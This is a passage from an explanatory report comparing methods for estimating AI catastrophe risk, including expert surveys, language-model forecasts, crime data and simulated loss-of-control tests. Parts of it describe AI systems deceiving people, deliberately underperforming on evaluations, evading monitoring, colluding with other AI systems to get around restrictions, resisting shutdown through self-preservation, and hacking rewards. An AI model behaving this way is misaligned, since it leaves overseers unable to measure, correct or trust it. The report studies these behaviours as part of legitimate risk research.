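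of cases. Ignoring the common cause would make the estimate too low by more than a third. The network can also take in new evidence. Once an attacker has passed the first step, the chance that he is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and his chance at the second step rises from 50% to 82%.

The cyber study uses a simple network in which each step depends on the step before it and on a benchmark score. It does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. The method paper describes a more serious common cause, which is that the tests may understate what an AI system can do because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system underperformed on purpose. Every risk estimate would then be too low, and the chance of this could matter more than any other parameter.

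The number of probabilities a model needs grows quickly as links are added. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and for most AI dangers there are no data to fill it. Many participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that such detail is worthwhile with so little evidence.

Bayesian networks are worst at scenarios with feedback, because their arrows cannot form a loop. In a long cyber conflict, attacks lead to better defences, which lead to different attacks. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system might change its behaviour in response to the people trying to contain it. A modeller can imitate the time steps of a climate model by copying the network for each period, but a 20-node network covering 12 months then has 240 nodes, and the modeller has to estimate how each month depends on the last.

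### Bands instead of exact numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give up precision to cover more dangers. Their assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, and of the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they look for harm the system could cause by succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something important. They then place each scenario in one of six severity bands. The bands have limits for deaths, money, jobs and the environment, of which the limits for deaths are the easiest to compare.

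| Severity | Deaths | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | A bad crash with several cars |
| 2 | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4 | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The assessors also choose a band for likelihood. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the bands below continue down in factors of ten. The last band is for events that are practically impossible. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

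A probability range suits dangers for which nobody could defend an exact figure. Two people who disagree over whether the probability is 3% or 6% may well agree that it is between 1% and 10%. The assessors must also write down their evidence and assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

The bands are very wide, though. A scenario of severity 5 with a likelihood between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 gets risk level 8. Its expected deaths could be anywhere from

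3.5 million × 0.01 = 35,000 to 500 million × 0.1 = 50 million

which is a factor of more than 1,400. A new AI system could raise the chance of such an event from 2% to 8% without changing its level. The top band for severity has a similar problem. It would hold both the 926 million people left without food in the 16 Tg case of Xia and colleagues and the 5.3 billion in the 150 Tg case.

The method also handles an accumulation of separate dangers badly, because its summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios and does not add them up. Imagine 100 independent scenarios of severity 5, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Each one gets level 7, and so does the summary. But the chance that at least one of them happens is

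1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

which would be level 8 for a single scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer the maximum because an average would hide the worst scenario among milder ones. That is a good argument against averaging, but it does not answer the case for a sum.

Murray and colleagues' approach is more useful for ordinary cybercrime, where at least some data exist and a doubling of losses matters, but the bands are better for a first survey of what a new AI system might do.

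### An epidemic started by one person

Luca Righetti's 2025 model for the Centre for the Governance of AI deals with biological attacks. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Righetti starts with a hypothetical test result in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a terrorist acting alone. The estimate depends heavily on how many of the people who gained the ability would want to use it.

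To turn such a change into expected deaths, a modeller also needs the average toll of an epidemic, which is hard to estimate. If 99 out of 100 epidemics killed 10,000 people each and one killed 100 million, the average would be about a million, and 99% of the expected deaths would come from the largest epidemic. An expert who considered only the typical epidemic would estimate a hundredth of the correct average. Expected deaths from an AI-enabled epidemic therefore depend mostly on the most severe cases, for which there is the least evidence.

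### Extinction in the RAND study

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon worked in the opposite direction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study for the research institute RAND. They started from the outcome, human extinction, and examined whether an AI system could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They did not estimate the probability of extinction.

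The researchers considered nuclear winter and radioactive fallout as ways a nuclear war could kill people far from the explosions. They concluded that even a war with all the world's warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people live in so many places and because burning the areas with the most fuel would put less material into the air than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. This is consistent with Xia and colleagues' estimate that about a billion people would still have food after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot.

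The researchers found pathogens and geoengineering harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, so the AI system would then have to deal with the survivors. For any of the three routes, it would need to intend extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after the people who maintain it had died. They considered this extremely difficult but could not rule it out.

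Extinction is a very high threshold. A nuclear war that starved 5 billion people would not meet it, but it would still be by far the worst disaster in history, so the finding on nuclear war is not reassuring.

Another possible weakness of the study is that it considers the three routes largely separately. An epidemic during a nuclear winter would strike people who were already starving and had few working hospitals, and the two together could kill many who would have survived either one alone. The requirement of intent is also questionable, because an AI system that ran heavy industry for some other purpose might heat the planet as a side effect.

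The hardest objection to answer is that a system more capable than any human might find a method that no human has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, writing that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach to modelling. The objection applies to any list of scenarios, however long, and is a good reason not to read the RAND study as proof of safety. But it gives no indication of how likely such a method is, so it is a poor basis for any particular probability estimate.

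## Asking people and AI systems for probabilities

Any list of scenarios leaves out the paths to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Direct forecasting avoids this problem by asking people for the probability of the outcome itself, whatever the path. For a catastrophe from AI by 2030, estimates in recent surveys range from 0.08% to 21.5%, largely because researchers asked different people about different events. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war come from the same kind of survey and are also very uncertain, but climate and crop models can help estimate how many people the war would kill.

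### How a direct forecast works

A researcher defines an event and usually a deadline, and each participant gives a probability, often with written reasons. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* because computer models like those that help predict epidemics or the climate cannot easily capture politics and human decisions. Most evidence that good forecasters beat chance comes from questions about the next one to six months, a much shorter period than a forecast for 2050 covers.

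Numbers at least make opinions clear. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30%, but they told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good.

The result also depends on how the researcher combines the answers. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 2% and the mean is 13.6%. The median would stay the same if the last person answered 6% instead of 60%. A few very high answers can therefore make the mean of one survey much higher than the median of another, even if the two groups hold the same views.

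### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In this survey, a global catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million of 8 billion people.

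The participants considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
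| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute's headline claim is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That is the ratio for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is 12.5. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would drop to 5 if the median for slow progress were 0.2% instead of 0.08%, and few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart. In percentage points, the increase is smallest in 2030, at 0.92, compared with 4 in 2050 and 8 in 2100.

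Each figure assumes a particular speed of progress, so an overall forecast also needs the probability of each scenario. For someone who considers only these two and gives the rapid one a 30% chance, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Many of the experts probably considered the rapid scenario unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, the median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work only around 2050, if it does so this century. AI has advanced quickly since then, and it now also looks unlikely that AI will still be only an assistant in 2030.

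In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. They also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe, so two people who expected the same engineered epidemic could give different answers. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also large.

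In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions in the panel's early surveys, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Adding experts would make the median more stable but would not reduce either source of variation.

### The Delphi study and its severity scale

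*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covers 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. The table shows three of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale.

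| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
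| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming no new safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12% when practical, affordable safeguards were assumed.

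An outcome can be catastrophic on this scale without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the result as a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions", which leaves out the thresholds for financial and societal harm. The financial threshold may be much easier to reach. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. AI did not cause all of these losses, but an expert who added up several years of AI-enabled fraud could reach the top level without imagining any single disaster.

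Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that their experts may be more worried than others in the field, because some volunteered for the study and all rated only the risks they specialise in.

The probabilities for the 24 risks cannot simply be combined either. The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as the highest single figure, 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, it would be

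1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI's help, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and the study gives no good way to work one out.

### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

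| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5%–15.8% | 0%–70% |

The survey of researchers was unusually careful about who took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers invited every author they could reach who had published in a set of leading venues, and left the topic out of the invitation so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to reply. The researchers disagreed far more than the language models did.

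The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. They learned from much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys of experts, and their developers also trained them in how to answer. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources came up in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The same problem arises when two climate models agree because modellers gave both the same amount of soot.

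A standard formula shows how much independence matters. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate and that their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as good as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. For 241 models with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even at 0.1 the 241 models would be worth only about 10 independent forecasters.

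Kauk also considers whether the estimates of more capable models reflect knowledge about AI that people lack. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older models, but no higher. Both results could reflect better knowledge, but similar training could also explain the closer agreement. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published forecasts out of the training data, which would be a much better test than collecting estimates from more models.

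A single answer from a language model is also unreliable. Kauk asked each model five times at every setting, and differences among these repeated answers accounted for nearly half of the variation between single answers. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues had doubts about replacing human experts with language models, because the method is new and untested. They still wanted to test it, since human experts are scarce and expensive.

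### How the question changes the number

The estimates so far concern very different events.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | 1% (slow) or 5% (rapid) |
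| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |

The institute's two questions for 2050 show the effect of the threshold most clearly, because the same panel answered both. The median expert considered the smaller event 12 to 62 times as likely as the death of 10% of humanity.

The estimates also depend on the deadline. Assuming rapid progress, the median rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. The question put to AI researchers had no deadline, so one person may have been thinking of the next 30 years and another of the next thousand.

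A more extreme event does not always have a lower probability, because some of these events do not contain one another. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left people alive, that would be disempowerment but not a global catastrophe. An AI-designed epidemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it.

Even a careful researcher can misread the answers. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the first results from its LEAP panel, needed a correction after a critic spotted a mistake. Some of its "probabilities" of slow or rapid progress were predictions of how the panel would later vote. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a tenth of the panel to disagree.

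People can still disagree about a precise question, however. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to discuss the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. A survey's result therefore depends heavily on how many worried and sceptical people take part.

### Probabilities of nuclear war

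Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war also come from opinion. In 2024 Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public.

In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10%, a higher threshold, close to the one in the 2026 AI survey.

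| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 12 experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons, 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% |
| AI, experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI, experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the nuclear experts' figures lie between those for the two AI scenarios. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, the nuclear forecasts are four years older, and 12 experts is a very small sample.

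The nuclear surveys are also inconsistent with each other. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, while those of 2024 gave only a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. A war that kills 10 million people should be more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. The different deadlines don't explain this, since the forecasts equal about 0.06% a year for the larger disaster and 0.05% for the smaller one.

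The medians also leave out a great deal of disagreement. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) asked 36 nuclear experts, country specialists, forecasters and others about a set of imaginary crises, each starting with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of escalation from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by a factor of 10²⁰.

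Part of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement in the result. The nuclear specialists were as pessimistic as the forecasters, but the two groups treated time differently. The forecasters said they would have lowered their estimates if the question had covered only one year, while some nuclear specialists expected a war to develop so quickly that a one-year limit would have made little difference.

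Breaking a forecast into parts can still be useful. The median expert of Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. Invasion would then account for

0.25 × 10% = 2.5 percentage points

or half of the total. Fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, to 15%, but the experts gave it only a 5% chance by 2030, so it would account for just 0.75 points.

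Experts may give AI and nuclear weapons similar chances of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 US national security specialists, which the Institute for Security and Technology ran between April and July 2026. Of these specialists, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe. Their median estimate was therefore below the 5% that nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, so the survey may overrepresent people who already considered AI important.

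The larger difference between the two subjects is in how researchers estimate deaths. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the explosions alone kill at least 27 million people in every war it models, well above the 10 million threshold. But even the largest war, with 360 million direct deaths, would not kill a tenth of the population without a famine. With a famine, a war that produces 16 Tg of soot would kill that many. Anyone who estimates the chance that nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity therefore needs a view on nuclear winter. Someone who accepts the Los Alamos results on smoke should give a much lower probability than someone who accepts those from Rutgers and Colorado, and each can point to calculations that others can check.

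For AI, forecasters have to judge the death toll as well as the probability. A 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 means at least 40 million expected deaths if it kills 10% of humanity, but 400 million if it kills everyone. Asking the same people about several death-toll thresholds would narrow this range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the 2022 tournament took this approach to nuclear war, with questions about an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, a global catastrophe and human extinction.

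## Testing estimates of AI catastrophe

Researchers can check parts of a nuclear winter model against volcanic eruptions and wildfires, but no past event resembles an AI catastrophe closely enough to test estimates of one in the same way. They can instead check how well forecasters have predicted AI progress, compare modelled losses with reported ones, and watch how AI systems behave in simulations where the systems can do no damage. These tests give some evidence about the early steps of an AI scenario but almost none about the death toll.

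### The 2022 forecasts, three years on

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

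Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
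| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected. That makes them closer to one surprise than to four, so the experts' lead is much smaller than the factor of 65 suggests.

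The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not underestimate progress in all new technology.

A mistake about how fast AI will progress also affects estimates of catastrophe. The median expert in the institute's 2026 survey thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely if progress is rapid.

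The most accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term risks, so they had no shared view that others could adopt. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then did not happen. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe will score well every year until there is one, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence of insight. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extends the current trend.

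### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as skilled people do. Metaculus, a website for forecasting tournaments, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, though.

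On 20 August, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports a similar result on the institute's own test.

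This record makes the language models' 10% estimate of existential risk a little more interesting but does not validate it. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. A forecaster can look up Tesla's earlier quarters, and bot builders can adjust their bots after each season's scores. For human extinction, there are no earlier cases to look up, and a forecast will not be scored in time to be useful.

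Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives many unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, and the true chance is 1%. Even after 300 such questions, there would still be a

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

chance that none of the events had happened and the forecaster looked perfect. The spring comparison had 297 questions in all, and few of them can have been about events that unlikely.

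Waiting for the outcome helps little. The worried and sceptical groups that the institute brought together put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. If these chances are spread evenly over 75 years, the worried group's estimate implies a 94% chance of getting through the next 20 years, and the sceptics' estimate almost 100%. Someone who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would, after 20 years without a catastrophe, give the worried group a probability of

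0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 1.00) ≈ 48%

That is barely different from 50%. The next large batch of tournament questions, due to resolve in 2030, should at least show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

### Reported losses from cybercrime

Cybercrime happens every day, so it offers the best chance to check a scenario model against real harm. Murray and colleagues' cyber models estimate the expected loss in dollars per year from each kind of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes that modellers review a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but the yearly figures show no effect.

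The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. It would be easy to attribute the rise to AI, but losses grew faster before capable chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, which is

√(10.3 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 1.57

or 57% a year. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27% a year. This does not show that AI had no effect, because nobody knows what losses would have been without it. Other causes were at work too. More than half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency, for example, and a change in its popularity could raise or lower the total whatever AI does.

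Changes in reporting blur the figures further. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that true losses were over seven times the reported ones. Victims would then be reporting about 14% of what they lose. If that share rose to 17% and crime stayed the same, reported losses would grow by

17 ÷ 14 − 1 ≈ 21%

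which is most of the increase between 2024 and 2025.

For 2025 the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI, which it had not done in the two previous years. These complaints account for $893 million, or 4% of all losses. One year of data provides no trend to compare with a model. The label also records only that a complaint refers to AI, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, adds no evidence, since it appears to be the FBI's number multiplied by the same factor of seven.

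Fraudulent emails show how hard the comparison is. Murray and colleagues estimated a larger effect of AI there than in any other scenario, yet of the $216 million that the FBI recorded for phishing and spoofing, only $10 million came from complaints that mention AI. Victims of a well-written email usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it, so the small share is weak evidence against the estimate.

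The data are even worse for ransomware, the category that includes the only scenario with estimates from human experts. The FBI recorded $32 million in losses but calls the figure artificially low, because it excludes lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no loss. Murray and colleagues add that ransom payments can vary widely from year to year, so even a model with the right average could look wrong in any given year.

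Reported losses could therefore show that a model is wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of two. They are also mainly evidence about fraud, which makes up 85% of the total, and a model that predicts fraud losses accurately could still be badly wrong about an attack on a power grid.

### Simulated loss of control

Nobody can observe a real loss of control and then try again, so researchers give AI systems the chance to misbehave in a simulation. In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested whether short, cheap tests predict what a system does in longer simulated tasks. They measured three factors with 29 short tests: whether a system pursues aims its users did not intend, whether it has the skills to do harm, and whether it can evade monitoring. They then multiplied the results:

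loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A system with factor scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 gets an overall score of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If better monitoring halves the last factor, the overall score falls to 0.1. Multiplying the factors reflects the assumption that loss of control requires all three, so a highly capable system with no harmful motive gets an overall score of zero.

The researchers ran 13 AI systems through 20 risk scenarios with 20 cases each, such as pursuing a hidden aim or working with other AI systems to get around a restriction. They counted a failure only if the system achieved the harmful aim and a weaker AI system, which checked the record afterwards, missed it. Across the 260 pairs of system and scenario, the correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.57. The score therefore accounts for about

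0.57² ≈ 32%

of the variation in failure rates. Some of the rest is chance, because 20 cases give only a rough failure rate.

When the researchers averaged over all scenarios, the correlation rose to 0.84. That correlation is based on only 13 systems, and the standard formula for a sample of that size gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The true range is probably wider, because five of the systems belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and are not fully independent.

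The result is good evidence that the short tests measure something relevant to longer tasks. It also reveals differences that a test of skill alone would miss. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the difference in evasion. Extra training and monitoring aimed at a system's weak points also lowered its failure rate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened and observed the effect.

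A correlation tests whether the systems are ranked in the right order but not whether the estimated level of danger is right, which is the main problem for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If every failure rate in the simulation were a thousand times lower, the correlation would be the same. The researchers also built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, the same components they used for the score. A real loss of control might involve something that neither the short tests nor the scenarios contain.

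*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind, drawn from 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. For each study, three reviewers judged whether the test measures the intended property, whether it covers all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

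They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (gaming the measure people use to grade a system). The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), though more generous scoring could reverse that result. The two available studies of autonomous replication gave conflicting evidence.

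The ratings describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. They are low mainly because the test methods are immature, and only in a few cases because researchers looked for a property and did not find it. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues also point out that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and that the AI systems date from mid-2025 or earlier. Weak ratings for those systems give little reassurance about today's much more capable ones.

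Better experiments could close part of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. The most realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues suspect that strong evidence from realistic conditions may be unobtainable for the most dangerous properties.

### Testing a risk model in parts

Models of AI catastrophe are hard to validate because validation requires observing the outcomes that the models are meant to prevent. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe found no way around this problem. They ranked validation among the least developed parts of the field and proposed some partial substitutes for it.

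Modellers can test how far the result moves when each input changes. Suppose that the damage per attack could be anywhere from $2 million to $60 million, while the number of attempts per attacker is between three and five. The first range alone can change the total by a factor of 30 and the second by a factor of less than 2, so new data on damage would narrow the estimate far more. Modellers can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes these checks is consistent but could still give wrong estimates.

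The more promising proposal is to test single steps with randomised trials. Researchers would give an AI system to one group of novice hackers but not another, then compare the difference between the groups with the modellers' prediction. This is a real test as long as the modellers record their prediction before seeing the result, as the scientists who forecast the effects of the Kuwait oil fires did.

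Such trials need many people to detect a small effect. In the invented attack described earlier, AI raised the chance of success at each of three steps from 37% to 43%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,040 people

Detecting a rise of 20 percentage points would require only about 94 people per group. Trials of a practical size can therefore detect large effects at a single step, but would probably miss several small effects that together make the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

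The workshop also recommended keeping a list of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for each. Modellers would then revise the affected assumptions whenever a new AI system or type of attack appeared, without waiting for a yearly update. This would help them catch a model that has gone out of date, but it would not show that a model is right.

### Which links researchers can test now

The table follows a misuse scenario from the AI system to the harm, with loss of control in a row of its own.

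| Link | Test available now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skills of the AI system | Benchmarks and realistic exercises | The system may recognise the test or underperform |
| Help to an attacker at one step | Randomised trials | Small effects need very large groups |
| Behaviour of the system itself | Contained simulations | They rank systems but do not give a real-world rate |
| Frequency and cost of common attacks | Crime reports | Reporting and other causes change too |
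| Number of people who would attempt mass murder | Past attacks | Very few cases, mostly from before capable AI |
| Deaths in the most severe cases | No direct test | No comparable event |

Randomised trials are probably the best use of new funding, because they test how much an AI system's skills help a person succeed, which scenario models now estimate almost entirely from expert opinion. However, no trial can measure how many people would want to start an epidemic, or how many people the worst epidemics would kill.

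## Which methods transfer, and how uncertainty differs

Nuclear winter researchers have spent forty years finding out how much of their estimates they can calculate and how much they have to assume. The way they organise the work suits AI risk well, but most of their equations do not, because few AI catastrophes would happen through a process that known equations describe. Most of the uncertainty in a nuclear winter estimate comes from one or two steps, while estimates of AI risk seem to be uncertain throughout.

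### How errors add up in a chain

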